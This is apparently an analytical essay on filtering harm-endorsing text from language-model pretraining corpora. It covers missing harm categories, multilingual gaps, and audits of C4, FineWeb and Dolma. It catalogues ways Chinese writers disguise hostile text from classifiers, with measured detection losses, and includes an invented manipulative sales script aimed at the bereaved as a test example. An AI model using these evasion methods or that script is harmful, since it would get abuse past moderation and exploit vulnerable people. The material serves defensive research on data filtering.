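People disagree about who should decide which sources are reliable. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* describes how Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger attributes its editors' preference for CNN over outlets such as The Federalist to partisan bias and wants them to abolish "source blacklists". Triedman also does contract work for Wikimedia Enterprise, which is connected to Wikipedia, although he did the study independently. But he and Mantzarlis repeated the comparison with ratings from outside Wikipedia,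 and the lowest-rated sites still made up three times as large a share of Grokipedia's citations as of Wikipedia's. Sanger's complaint is a good reason not to treat every blacklisted outlet as extremist, but it has little bearing on a neo-Nazi forum.

### Unpopular research argued in good faith

A filter that removed every scholarly page with an offensive conclusion would also remove honest research. Historians sometimes revise death tolls downwards, and researchers need to be able to report unwelcome differences between groups.

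One sign of bad faith is that a historian's errors all favor his own case, and this counted against Irving. A careless historian should make some mistakes that hurt his case. Another sign is how a historian treats contrary evidence. An honest historian who doubted the eleven deaths would explain why the registers might be incomplete and say what evidence would change his mind. Neither sign is conclusive, because honest scholars can be stubborn and a propagandist can add a paragraph on limitations.

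Labellers also have to look outside the text to find one-sided errors, which takes people a lot of effort and which models do unreliably. *Anti-AI in the Wild* gave six language models the same criteria that its annotators had used to find errors in Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.92. An LLM judge may therefore be able to recognise what an essay recommends but not whether its evidence is sound.

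An author's good faith also doesn't determine whether a text endorses harm. A philosopher may argue, carefully and sincerely, that torturing a prisoner would be justified if it were the only way to find a bomb. Her article endorses harm because it presents torture as justified in that case, although it may be excellent philosophy, while a dishonest study of average incomes might not endorse any harm. Labellers need separate fields for whether a text endorses harm and whether its scholarship is trustworthy, so that a developer can treat the philosopher differently from Cartwright.

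A labeller can check a text without outside sources by supposing that every factual claim in it is true and asking whether the recommended treatment follows. Even if the Vellish had less self-control on average, nobody would be entitled to burn their homes. The historian needs a further premise, that the Vellish's safety counts for little, and he leaves the reader to supply it. An author who reports the same survey and proposes more youth clubs needs no such premise.

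This check does, to some extent, put the labeller's moral views in place of the author's. Reasonable people will disagree about whether punishment, war and abortion involve a harm, or whether that harm is justified. Guidelines can't make the judgement purely factual, but they can reduce the problem by naming the harms they cover and allowing "uncertain" as an answer.

### Advice that recommends manipulation or exploitation

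Business guides and advice columns can recommend harm as a technique. Their authors seldom express hostility towards anyone, and often the recommendation itself is the only sign of approval.

| Kind of advice | Neutral wording | What the reader would do |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure selling | "Create urgency at the close." | Invent a deadline so that the customer can't compare prices |
| Interface design | "Add friction to the cancellation flow." | Hide the button that ends a subscription |
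| Dating | "Treat hesitation as a test and keep escalating." | Ignore a partner's refusal |
| Employment | "Keep crews on contractor terms to stay lean." | Deny workers the sick pay and overtime that the law gives them |

The wording makes the people affected easy to overlook. Customers become "conversions" and a refusal becomes "hesitation". In 2004 the psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick introduced the term "ethical fading" for the process in which people stop seeing the moral side of a decision, so they can act against their own principles without feeling conflicted. Like Bandura, they saw euphemistic language as one of the causes. A manager who asks how to reduce cancellations may never ask whether it is fair to trap people in a subscription.

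The same phrases can describe honest practice. A shop creates urgency by announcing that a sale ends on Sunday, and a bank adds friction by making customers confirm a large transfer. A labeller can ask whether the method works only because the other person is misled or can't easily refuse. If the sale really ends on Sunday, the shop's announcement works even on customers who know all the facts, whereas an invented deadline stops working once customers find out it is false.

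The council's critic would have been glad to end the rent subsidy without evicting anyone, but a guide to inventing deadlines has no harmless alternative, because its method is to mislead the customer. Hard bargaining falls somewhere in between. A buyer who knows that the seller needs money urgently may offer a low price without deceiving anyone, and labellers will disagree about when such an offer becomes exploitation.

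### Why harm taxonomies omit it

The taxonomy in *Towards Safer Pretraining* has five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. The study also uses a test set from OpenAI, whose harmful examples concern sexual content, hate, violence, and self-harm. Neither the taxonomy nor the test set has a category for manipulation or exploitation.

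Many definitions of harm come from moderating conversations, which is one reason they can miss harm endorsed in business prose. A moderator protects the people who read a message, and Perspective defines toxicity by whether a comment would make someone leave the discussion. A sales guide gives its readers no reason to leave because they stand to gain from it, and the customer who loses money will probably never see it.

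Definitions of hate speech don't cover this material either, because manipulative selling isn't usually aimed at a particular group. A category for illegal activities covers some cases, and the one in *Towards Safer Pretraining* includes detailed guides to financial fraud. But the law on selling and employment differs between countries, some manipulative methods are legal, and writers who recommend evading labour law rarely say so. It is also harder to write a rule that separates manipulation from ordinary persuasion than a rule against pornography, which may discourage developers from trying.

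A missing category affects the whole process of building a filter. The researchers used a prompt based on their taxonomy to select about 50,000 candidates for their test set from a million web pages. A page of manipulative sales advice could easily fail to match any category and drop out at that step. Experts would then never label it, and the filter's measured recall would not fall when it missed similar pages. HarmFormer has one output for each of the five categories, so it can flag such a page only by misclassifying it.

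MentalManip, a 2024 dataset, contains film dialogues labelled for whether one character is manipulating another. It could help a model recognise manipulation techniques, but a film that shows a husband manipulating his wife does not necessarily endorse it. A sales guide can recommend manipulation without containing any dialogue, so a classifier trained only on the dialogues might flag the film script and miss the guide.

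### A sales guide and three kinds of filter

Suppose a training manual for a roofing company contains this paragraph:

> Recently bereaved homeowners are the most responsive segment. Call within ten days of the funeral, before relatives take over the household accounts, and open with a warm word about the deceased. If the client asks for time to think, explain that the price lapses at midnight. It can be renewed in the morning. Branches that adopted this sequence raised conversion by 18%.

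The table gives the likely response of each filter. An LLM judge has two rows because its answer depends on the guidelines.

| Filter | What it would respond to | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical scorer | "Bereaved", "funeral" and "deceased", which suggest sympathy more than abuse, and the friendly word "warm" | Low score |
| Quality filter | Complete sentences, clear instructions and a statistic | Keeps the page |
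| LLM judge with the five categories above | No attack on a group, no sexual content and no self-harm, but possibly fraud | Depends on whether it treats the false deadline as illegal |
| LLM judge with an added category for manipulation | A deadline that the author admits is false, and a call timed to exclude relatives | Flags the page |

The sentence about renewing the price is the best evidence in the paragraph. A more careful author would leave it out, and the judge would then have to rely on the timing of the call, because the deadline could be real.

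An added category would need its own examples of harmless text. For instance, a consumer protection office might print the whole script to warn bereaved families about such calls. A developer would also need to test the category on honest advice about deadlines and cancellations, since ordinary marketing pages are far more common than manuals like this one.

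## Languages other than English and mixed-language text

Developers have no harm filter for most of the world's languages. If townspeople wrote in one of those languages that the eleven people killed in a riverside fire "deserved it", even this explicit approval would enter a corpus unchecked.

Screening designed around English also fails because word lists and classifiers carried over from English miss local codes, and because the language filter can misidentify the language of mixed or romanised text before any harm filter runs.

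### Apertus and the languages without a classifier

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes Apertus, an open Swiss model trained on text in 1,811 languages. Its developers trained toxicity classifiers for Chinese and eight European languages, including English. They used no toxicity filter outside the 20 languages with the most text.

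Each classifier uses the output of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that turns a document into a list of numbers. The training labels cover violence and abuse, as well as bias based on origin, gender, religion and ability. Harmful examples were scarce, so the developers counted a document as harmful if it scored above zero in any of these categories. They then dropped the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language.

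They did not apply the English classifier to two large English sources, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, because they considered the prompt used to select educational pages a sufficient filter. That prompt does not assess what a page's writer approves of.

### What a fixed percentage removes

Cutting 5% from every language assumes that each has about the same share of harmful text. The table shows the effect of this cut when the shares differ, using three invented languages with a million documents each and assuming perfect classifiers that rank every harmful document above every harmless one.

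| True share of harmful documents | Harmful documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Harmful documents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 12% | 50,000 | 0 | 70,000 |

In the first language, which might have little on the web besides scripture and encyclopedia articles, four out of five removed documents are harmless. In the third, which might have mostly forum posts, 7.4% of the remaining documents are harmful. A real classifier would make further mistakes in all three languages.

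The rule has a practical justification. The nine classifiers learned from different examples, so a score of 0.8 in Polish may not mean the same as 0.8 in Chinese, and a shared threshold could remove far too much in one language and almost nothing in another. A better approach would be to have speakers of each language label a random sample of pages, estimate the harmful share from it, and set that language's threshold to match.

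### The Hindi corpus GigaLekh

Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, used a fixed score instead of a fixed percentage. They built GigaLekh, a corpus of 83.6 million Hindi documents. Hindi is the world's third most spoken language but is not among Apertus's nine. They used the language model Qwen2.5-32B to rate the toxicity of 320,000 sampled documents from 1 to 5, then trained a smaller classifier on those ratings to score the whole corpus.

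The developers moved the 498,892 documents rated 4 or 5 (0.6% of the total) into a separate subset for research on toxicity. Removing 5% of the documents would have taken out more than eight times as many.

The low figure doesn't show that Hindi web pages are unusually harmless. Qwen's instructions reserve the top two ratings for text such as strong hate speech, explicit threats and severe insults, while slight rudeness gets a 2. This scale mostly measures how aggressive the language is, so a courteous endorsement of a massacre might well get a 1 or a 2.

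The classifier may also have missed documents that Qwen would have rated 4 or 5. On a test set, it put 89.6% of documents on the same side of the threshold as Qwen did, with a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for toxic and acceptable documents) of 0.74. These figures imply that its F1 on toxic documents was only about 0.54 and that it correctly flagged about 6% of the test set, ten times the share it flagged in the corpus. The test set therefore probably contained a much higher share of toxic text than the corpus does, so its results can't be used to estimate how much the classifier missed in the corpus.

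### Romanised and mixed text

GigaLekh's pipeline checks a page's language before its toxicity. It runs two language classifiers in turn and keeps a page only if each classifies it as Hindi with at least 69% confidence. A later rule removes pages with too few common Hindi words.

Many people type Hindi in Latin letters. An admirer of the man who lit the first torch might write "Nadi ab saaf hai", meaning "The river is clean now". A language classifier that learned Hindi mainly from text in Devanagari, its usual script, could easily mistake this for another language. The common-word rule would probably fail too, since a word list in Devanagari would match nothing in the sentence.

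Mixed-language text causes a similar problem. Fatimah and colleagues note that much online Hindi text contains some English. Suppose someone writes a whole page in the style of "Finally nadi saaf hai, thank you boys", and a language classifier gives it a 50% chance of being English and a 35% chance of being Hindi. English and Hindi pipelines with the usual 65% threshold would both drop it. That would keep the endorsement out of both corpora, but the same rule would discard bilingual people's everyday writing.

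Filters are more likely to miss an endorsement of harm when it is a small part of the page. A long English post that ends with one line of romanised Hindi is treated as English, so the Hindi is scored by an English toxicity classifier that was trained on hardly any text like it.

The closest evidence on how romanisation affects harm detection comes from Chinese. In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) converted offensive and harmless posts into pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters. GPT-4o's macro F1 fell from 0.796 to 0.741. The researchers told the model it was reading pinyin, but a filter in a pipeline would not have that information.

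### How Chinese writers disguise and allude

Translating an English word list into Chinese would produce the Chinese words for "kill" and for various slurs, but not "failed art student", an allusion to Hitler, or "Android", an insult for people the speaker considers low-grade. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 974 such terms, most of which look harmless when read literally.

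Classifiers carried over from one language to another can also misread harmless taboo expressions in the new language as hate, as Nozza found in research cited in *SPAR-Hate* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

Chinese also offers more ways to disguise a written word than English does. Mandarin has far more characters than syllables, so a writer can replace almost any character with another that sounds the same. An English sound-alike such as "Kovit" is a misspelling, but a Chinese homophone is a real character that a spellchecker would accept. Xiao and colleagues give the example of "people from Henan", a frequent target of regional insults, written with three other characters that sound like the original ones.

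A writer can also split a character into its parts, so that 树 ("tree") becomes 木又寸. A person can still see the original shape, but a tokenizer receives the characters for "wood", "again" and "inch". *ToxiTrace* (2026) points out that Chinese insults are usually phrases of several characters and that single characters are often ambiguous. Altering one character may therefore be enough to hide a phrase that a classifier has learned.

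Many of the Chinese tests use ToxiCN, a 2023 dataset of posts about gender, race, region and LGBTQ people from the sites Zhihu and Tieba. For *Cracking the Code* (2025), Wei, Li and colleagues had annotators sort 200 of its posts by how they encode hostility. About 80% of the posts used irony, metaphor, puns, in-group jargon, abbreviations or idioms, though the annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.43). As with English algospeak, restoring the original characters would undo many of the puns and abbreviations, such as "txl" for *tongxinglian*, "homosexual". It would not reveal the hostility in "little fairy", a compliment that has become a sarcastic insult for women.

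Describing these six types to a language model had mixed results. On ToxiCN, a Chinese version of Llama 2 13B had an F1 of 0.66 without the descriptions and at most 0.65 with them. When Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, the descriptions raised the F1 from 0.77 to as much as 0.81. The 0.81 came from the best of 21 variants, so the typical gain was smaller.

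### Detection before and after disguise

In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) disguised the offensive words in about 2,500 sentences from ToxiCN in eight ways and discarded the results that people found hard to read. The table shows the share of sentences that each of three of their nine models detected when the instructions were in Chinese.

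| Disguise | o3-mini | GPT-4o | Qwen-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 81% | 91% |
| Traditional characters | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| Full pinyin | 81% | 89% | 94% |
| Characters in a different order | 76% | 79% | 90% |
| Emoji | 71% | 73% | 90% |
| Similar-looking characters | 68% | 67% | 86% |
| Split characters | 67% | 74% | 83% |
| First letters of the pinyin | 57% | 56% | 79% |
| Homophones | 49% | 49% | 68% |

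o3-mini and GPT-4o missed about half of the sentences that used homophones. Traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, hid almost none and raised GPT-4o's detection rate, perhaps because a change of script in mid-sentence makes the model more likely to flag the sentence.

Switching the instructions to English lowered GPT-4o's detection rate on undisguised sentences only from 81% to 77%, but lowered its average across the eight disguises from 73% to 44%. A developer who wrote one English prompt for every language could therefore miss much of the disguised text without noticing a problem on undisguised text.

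Xiao and colleagues found smaller effects than Yang and colleagues did. They took 4,582 posts, half of them offensive, and replaced about 30% of the characters. GPT-4o's macro F1 fell from 0.796 to 0.727 with homophones and to 0.754 with emoji. The effects were probably smaller in part because their program replaced any word in its dictionary, while Yang and colleagues altered the offensive words themselves.

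Xiao and colleagues also report that a word list's score fell from 0.300 to 0.003 with homophones. Neither number can be a macro F1 on these posts, since a list that flagged nothing would still score 0.33. But one would expect a word list to fail almost completely on homophones.

Training on disguised examples can improve detection but also increase false positives. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on only ten such examples, its detection rate on split characters rose from 59% to 98%, but the share of harmless sentences it flagged rose from 3% to 31%. Native speakers who checked its explanations found that it often misinterpreted the disguised words. The model had apparently learned to treat odd-looking Chinese as toxic, which would lead it to flag harmless web text in which people use emoji and abbreviations for fun.

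### Whether large multilingual models close the gap

Newer models than these may know enough Chinese to understand most codes, and the results of Cui and colleagues support this for allusions. The table shows how several systems did on 490 harmful sentences that used terms from their collection and 134 harmless sentences with new slang. The false positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates.

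| System | Harmful sentences detected | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 6% | 1% |
| Alibaba's filter for user content | 26% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 3% |

Baidu's moderation service detected none of them, but it also flagged nothing in a separate set of openly toxic sentences, so this result doesn't show whether new slang is especially hard for it to detect.

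The test was easier than real filtering in two respects. A term entered the collection only if the first page of Google results showed its harmful meaning, which excludes codes that nobody has yet explained. Qwen3-Max also wrote the collection's example sentences, which seem to be the source of the harmful test items and may be clearer than what people post. The researchers also trained a much smaller model to search the web for unfamiliar terms, and it detected 93%. Searching could help with codes that appear after a model's training, but running searches for billions of pages would be expensive.

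Disguised characters still cause errors in newer models. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Chinese texts before and after splitting characters or replacing their parts with lookalike symbols. People could identify 99% of the altered characters even without context. After the changes, the share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points, and the share of harmless texts that they flagged rose by 4.7 points. Altering characters throughout a text raised the share of missed harmful texts by 12.5 points. Warning the models about disguised characters barely helped.

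These losses are smaller than many in the 2025 test, but Wang and colleagues did not add homophones, which had been the most effective disguise. Leading models have also improved since then.

Identifying who is under attack and how is harder. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract the target of each attack in Chinese posts and the words that attack it, then judge whether those words are hateful. With a few examples in the prompt, its F1 was 54 out of 100 for the targets alone but only 11 for getting all three exactly right. Much of that shortfall may come from disagreements about where a phrase begins and ends, which wouldn't affect a filter that only keeps or drops whole pages.

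Chinese is a favourable case, since models train on a great deal of it. Bangla has far less training text, and *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) found that none of 17 models labelled Bangla hate speech as reliably as people. GPT-4o mini's F1 was about 42% in one test. The researchers also told each model to label as a person with a particular identity, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels differed 31% of the time depending on whether the prompt called it a journalist. Larger models were not consistently better, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 was steadier than several of them.

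These figures probably understate how well a language model could filter Bangla today. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and they had to choose among six overlapping labels, such as "offensive" and "harmful". A filter needs only two labels, and the models were more accurate when they had fewer to choose from.

A newer model's results in English or Chinese may not carry over to Bangla, so a developer has to test the model on text that Bangla speakers have labelled. A small team can do the labelling, since three graduate students labelled the 5,000 comments that Hasan and colleagues used.

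## How much endorsing text survives in filtered web corpora

Nobody has yet counted the pages in a filtered web corpus that endorse harm by implication. *Towards Safer Pretraining* reports the closest measurement. A team at Microsoft labelled a million pages each from unfiltered Common Crawl and two filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb. They found a much smaller share of harmful sexual pages in the filtered corpora, but no smaller share of hateful ones.

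### Safe, topical and toxic pages

The team gave each page one of three labels for each of the five categories of harm. A page is safe if it has nothing to do with the harm, topical if it discusses the harm without promoting it, and toxic if it promotes the harm. Under hate and violence, for example, a history of American riots is topical, while a page that praises terrorism is toxic.

These labels nearly match the distinction between discussing harm and endorsing it. However, the researchers define toxic pages as "explicitly harmful", so implicit endorsement has no obvious label. Someone who followed the definitions closely could label the scholarly defence of the riverside fire "topical".

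The team gave GPT-4o a prompt called TTP (Topical and Toxic Prompt), which contains guidelines and worked examples, and had the model reason before answering. GPT-4o labelled all three million pages with this prompt, so the prevalence figures come from GPT-4o and not from HarmFormer, the smaller model trained on some of its labels.

### What GPT-4o found in the three corpora

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
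|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic, hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic, ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic, illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic, self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic in any category | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical, hate and violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

The share of toxic sexual pages in C4 is less than a quarter of that in Common Crawl. In both filtered corpora, the share of toxic hate and violence is slightly larger than in Common Crawl, and the share of ideological harm, which includes disinformation and political radicalisation, is more than twice as large. Because of rounding, the increase in hate and violence could range from almost nothing to more than a doubling. The increase in ideological harm is clearer because the unrounded figure for Common Crawl is 0.24%.

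FineWeb is almost as toxic overall as the unfiltered crawl, largely because of pages in the self-inflicted harm category. Across the three corpora, 91% of the toxic pages in this category concerned extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts. Advice on extreme dieting often reads like ordinary health writing, which may be why it passes the filters.

None of the rows separates blunt endorsement from implicit endorsement. The researchers draw a similar distinction only in a remark about sexual content. In Common Crawl, 78% of it was explicit pornography, while in C4 and FineWeb about half (52%) was subtler, such as racy descriptions of people. If the same is true of hate, the hateful pages left after filtering will be subtler on average than those in the raw crawl, but nobody has checked this.

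### How a share can rise while the count falls

Hate can make up a larger share of C4 even if filtering reduced the number of hateful pages. Dodge and colleagues counted 1.1 billion English pages in the crawl snapshot behind C4, and 365 million remained after all the filters. Multiplying these totals by the shares above gives roughly how many pages of each type there were before and after filtering.

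| | Before filtering | In C4 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All English pages | 1.1 billion | 365 million | 33% |
| Toxic, sexual content | 24 million | 1.8 million | 8% |
| Toxic, hate and violence | 2.2 million | 1.1 million | 50% |
| Toxic, ideological harm | 2.6 million | 1.8 million | 69% |

The filters removed about half of the toxic hate pages but two-thirds of all pages, so toxic hate pages made up a larger share of what remained. This calculation assumes that the study's Common Crawl pages resemble the April 2019 snapshot, which may not be quite true.

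Common Crawl contains more shopping pages, which quality filters tend to remove, while C4 and FineWeb contain relatively more news, health and law. The researchers use this difference to explain why topical pages are more common in the filtered corpora. They don't apply it to toxic pages, but it may help explain those too, because a page that promotes hatred or a conspiracy theory can be written as an article and pass the same filters as news.

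### Which filters each corpus applied

C4 excludes pages with hateful and sexual keywords, using Shutterstock's word list. The Microsoft team says FineWeb excludes such pages too, but this appears to be wrong. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe an address blocklist for adult sites, an English filter, quality and repetition rules, and deduplication. They also adopted some of C4's mechanical rules, such as dropping pages that contain a curly bracket, but they neither tested nor adopted the word list.

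A search of a later corpus supports this. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) indexed 8.6 trillion tokens of the training data for Apertus, a Swiss model. Nearly all of the English web text in the index comes from an educational selection of FineWeb. They found 661.6 million English documents with at least one term from the same word list, or roughly one in eight, estimated from the indexing speed. If FineWeb's developers had applied the list, it would have removed these documents. The most common matches were "sex", "sexual" and "sexually", and the researchers note that the most frequent terms are often harmless.

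Even in C4, the word list can't explain most of the fall in sexual pages. The list removed 30 million pages. If 31% of them were largely sexual, as in the sample that Dodge and colleagues examined, it removed about 9 million sexual pages, but the table above implies that C4 lost about 22 million toxic sexual pages. The rest probably failed the mechanical rules, because many pornographic pages consist of links and short captions instead of sentences.

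Neither corpus had a filter aimed at approval of violence, so a politely written page had little to get past.

### How far to trust the labels

The two experts who labelled the 491 test pages agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o had a recall of 61% on hate and violence, missing about 17 of the 43 toxic pages. Perspective would have been a weaker tool, since it caught only about half of all the toxic pages in the set.

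HarmFormer would be a poor replacement for GPT-4o at detecting hate and violence, where its F1 is 0.51. It caught 44% of the pages that GPT-4o had labelled toxic. If GPT-4o catches 61% of the truly toxic pages and HarmFormer catches 44% of those, about 27% of the truly toxic pages would be caught by both. HarmFormer may also catch some that GPT-4o missed, but scores based on GPT-4o's labels don't measure this.

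The recall of 61% is probably too high for implicit endorsement. The experts saw only pages that GPT-4o had already picked out with a broader prompt. That prompt missed nothing when the researchers tested it on about 200 pages, but they had collected those pages by searching the web for topics in their taxonomy. A search for "terrorism" is unlikely to find implicit endorsement such as the toast to lantern night.

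Precision is harder to extrapolate from the test set to the web. About 9% of the test pages were toxic for hate and violence, around 30 times the share that GPT-4o found in C4. GPT-4o flagged about 36 test pages for hate and violence, and about 26 of them were toxic, a precision of 73%. The other 10 were mistakes, out of 448 pages, which is an error rate of 2.2%. At that rate, GPT-4o would have wrongly flagged 22,000 of the million C4 pages, but it flagged only about 3,000 in total. Its error rate must therefore be far lower on ordinary web pages, most of which have nothing to do with hate. But even an error rate of 0.15% would make half of the 3,000 flags wrong.

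The mistakes also affect the comparison between corpora. Many of the mislabelled pages were news reports of hateful or violent incidents, and such topical pages are more than twice as common in C4 as in Common Crawl. If GPT-4o mislabelled about 6% of these topical pages as toxic, that would account for the whole rise in the share of toxic hate from 0.2% to 0.3%. If it mislabelled 10%, the true share could have fallen about as steeply as the share of sexual pages. The test set doesn't rule out a 10% error rate, because the 10 mistakes could amount to as much as 17% of its 59 topical pages about hate and violence.

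The study gives fairly good evidence that C4's filters left a larger share of ideological harm, and weaker evidence that they did the same for hate. To produce the increase in ideological harm, GPT-4o would have to mislabel nearly 30% of the topical pages in that category, and it mislabelled at most 16% in the test set.

### An earlier audit of Common Crawl

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, found a similar pattern with older tools. They sampled 1% of the files in the November and December 2020 snapshot, kept 5.8 million pages after language filtering, and ran three hate speech detectors on them. HateSonar, the classifier that later helped select tweets for Latent Hatred, flagged 4.02% of the pages, and DELIMIT, a BERT-based model, flagged 5.24%. A search for pages with at least three Hatebase terms matched 6.38%.

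These shares are more than 20 times the 0.2% that GPT-4o labelled toxic for hate and violence. The web probably has not changed that much, so most of the difference must come from the tools and definitions. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged, for instance, were pornography that mentioned violence towards an ethnic group. Requiring only one Hatebase term instead of three would have raised the share to 17.78%.

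Luccioni and Viviano also tested a common quality filter. It uses a language model trained on Wikipedia to measure each page's perplexity, which is low when the model predicts the text well. They divided the pages into three equal groups by perplexity and compared the group with the lowest perplexity with the whole sample.

| Share of pages flagged | All pages | Best third by perplexity |
|---|---|---|
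| Three or more sexual terms | 1.36% | 0.42% |
| Three or more hate terms | 6.38% | 6.19% |
| HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% |
| DELIMIT | 5.24% | 5.77% |

Keeping only the third of pages most like Wikipedia would have cut the share of sexual pages by more than two-thirds but barely changed the share flagged for hate. The detectors are error-prone and may have flagged many harmless articles in that third. Still, the result fits the idea that quality filters remove pornography because of how it is written, and that hateful text often isn't written that way.

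### Audits of newer corpora

*Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026), the most useful recent audit, examined 200,000 random documents from Dolma, the corpus used to train the earlier Olmo models. Penedo and colleagues report that the Common Crawl part of Dolma had already been filtered for toxicity using both rules and classifiers. Nikolaev and Mattheis asked four open language models whether each document met any of three definitions of extremism. GPT-4o mini then checked every document that a model had flagged, and a human expert read some of the results.

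| Model | Flagged | Confirmed by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,262 | 280 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 986 | 274 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 526 | 241 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 390 | 217 |

The number of documents flagged varied more than threefold between models, but the number confirmed varied much less. An audit using one model and no second check could therefore report almost any share between 0.2% and 0.6%.

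Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, then read 30 of the documents that both Gemma and GPT-4o mini had flagged. She classified ten as extremist and six as hate speech. The others included four news articles and four texts from outside Europe and North America that she couldn't judge without more context. If 16 out of 30 is typical of everything GPT-4o mini confirmed, about 129 (24%) of the 526 documents that Qwen 3.5 flagged were extremist or hateful. This estimate is rough because 30 documents is a small sample and GPT-4o mini may have rejected some correct flags. But it suggests that precision can fall this low when nearly all the documents are harmless.

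Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that at least one document in 2,000 contains extremist narratives or hate speech. They call this a lower bound because they had no way to find documents the models missed. At that rate, Dolma's roughly five billion non-code documents would include about 2.5 million such documents. Even if they had overcounted tenfold, hundreds of thousands would remain.

Most of the material Mattheis and Nikolaev describe is open extremism or hatred, though they say many of the texts mix it with coded language. Mattheis put one document in a separate group for writing that makes extreme ideas seem normal. She and Nikolaev point out that authors often design such writing not to break any rules, so a method that begins with a definition of extremism will probably find little of it.

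The sources of the documents also show the limits of address blocklists. The 16 extremist or hateful documents each came from a different domain, and most of the openly extremist sites supplied only one document to the whole sample. One domain was an investigative archive of leaked chats from extremist groups, which a developer might well want to keep. The harassment forum Kiwi Farms would have been easier to block, since it supplied five documents.

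*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to score a sample of FineWeb pages for harm from 0 to 5. Most pages scored 0. A profanity checker and the safety model Llama Guard both matched these scores poorly. Small language models made strange mistakes on the same task. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to a student's account of building robotic sunglasses, and its stated reasons were self-harm and radiation.

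People may also have planted some of the harmful text in a corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that text posted in public comment sections could survive crawling and filtering on about 13 of every 10,000 pages.

### A rough estimate for C4

These figures can be combined into an estimate of how many pages in C4 implicitly endorse hate or violence:

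share of C4 = share flagged × precision ÷ recall × implicit share × endorsing share

Multiplying by precision removes the pages that GPT-4o flagged by mistake, and dividing by recall adds the toxic pages it missed. The last two terms narrow the result from toxic pages to those that endorse harm implicitly.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages flagged as toxic hate and violence | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
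| Flags that are correct (precision) | 24% | 48.5% | 73% |
| Toxic pages that GPT-4o catches (recall) | 61% | 45.5% | 30% |
| Toxic pages that are implicit | 34% | 60.5% | 87% |
| Of those, pages that endorse harm | 30% | 65% | 100% |
| Resulting share of C4 | 0.012% | 0.13% | 0.64% |
| Resulting number of pages | 44,000 | 460,000 | 2.3 million |

Each row has a different basis:

- **Precision** runs from the 24% calculated for Dolma to the 73% measured on the test set.
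- **Recall** is 61% at best. The 30% is a guess that GPT-4o catches about half as many when much of the endorsement is implicit.
- **The implicit share** comes from *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), which gives the implicit proportion of the harmful items in three English datasets. It is 34% in OffensEval, 35% in a set of Wikipedia comments and 87% in Latent Hatred.
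- **The endorsing share** allows for hateful text that doesn't present any harm as good. Incitement and threats made up about 30% of Latent Hatred, and the high case counts every page.

The middle column uses the midpoint of each range and has no other justification. This gives about one page in 800, or roughly 200 million tokens if the pages are average length for C4.

The high estimate is more than 50 times the low one, and the true figure could be lower or higher than both. The implicit shares come from short posts, and the shares for web pages may differ. C4's word list should have raised the implicit share by removing pages with slurs, which is a reason to favour the upper half of that range. The estimate leaves out four of the study's five categories, as well as manipulation and exploitation, which have no category. It would not count the sales manual for bereaved homeowners, for example.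 The total for all kinds of harm is therefore likely to be higher.

### An audit that would replace the estimate

Having people label a random sample of pages would narrow the estimate more than any refinement of these assumptions. If the middle estimate is right, labellers who read 10,000 random pages from C4 would find about 13 that implicitly endorse hate or violence. That would put the true share between roughly 0.07% and 0.22% with 95% confidence, a threefold range instead of a fiftyfold one. At two minutes a page, each labeller would need about 330 hours.

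Nikolaev and Mattheis decided against sampling the documents that their models had passed, because extremist text is so rare that they would learn little from a small sample. That is true of small samples, but if labellers read 3,000 random passed pages and found no endorsement, they could be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than 0.1% of all passed pages. An audit that skips the passed pages cannot measure recall, and it misses the pages where implicit endorsement is most likely to be.

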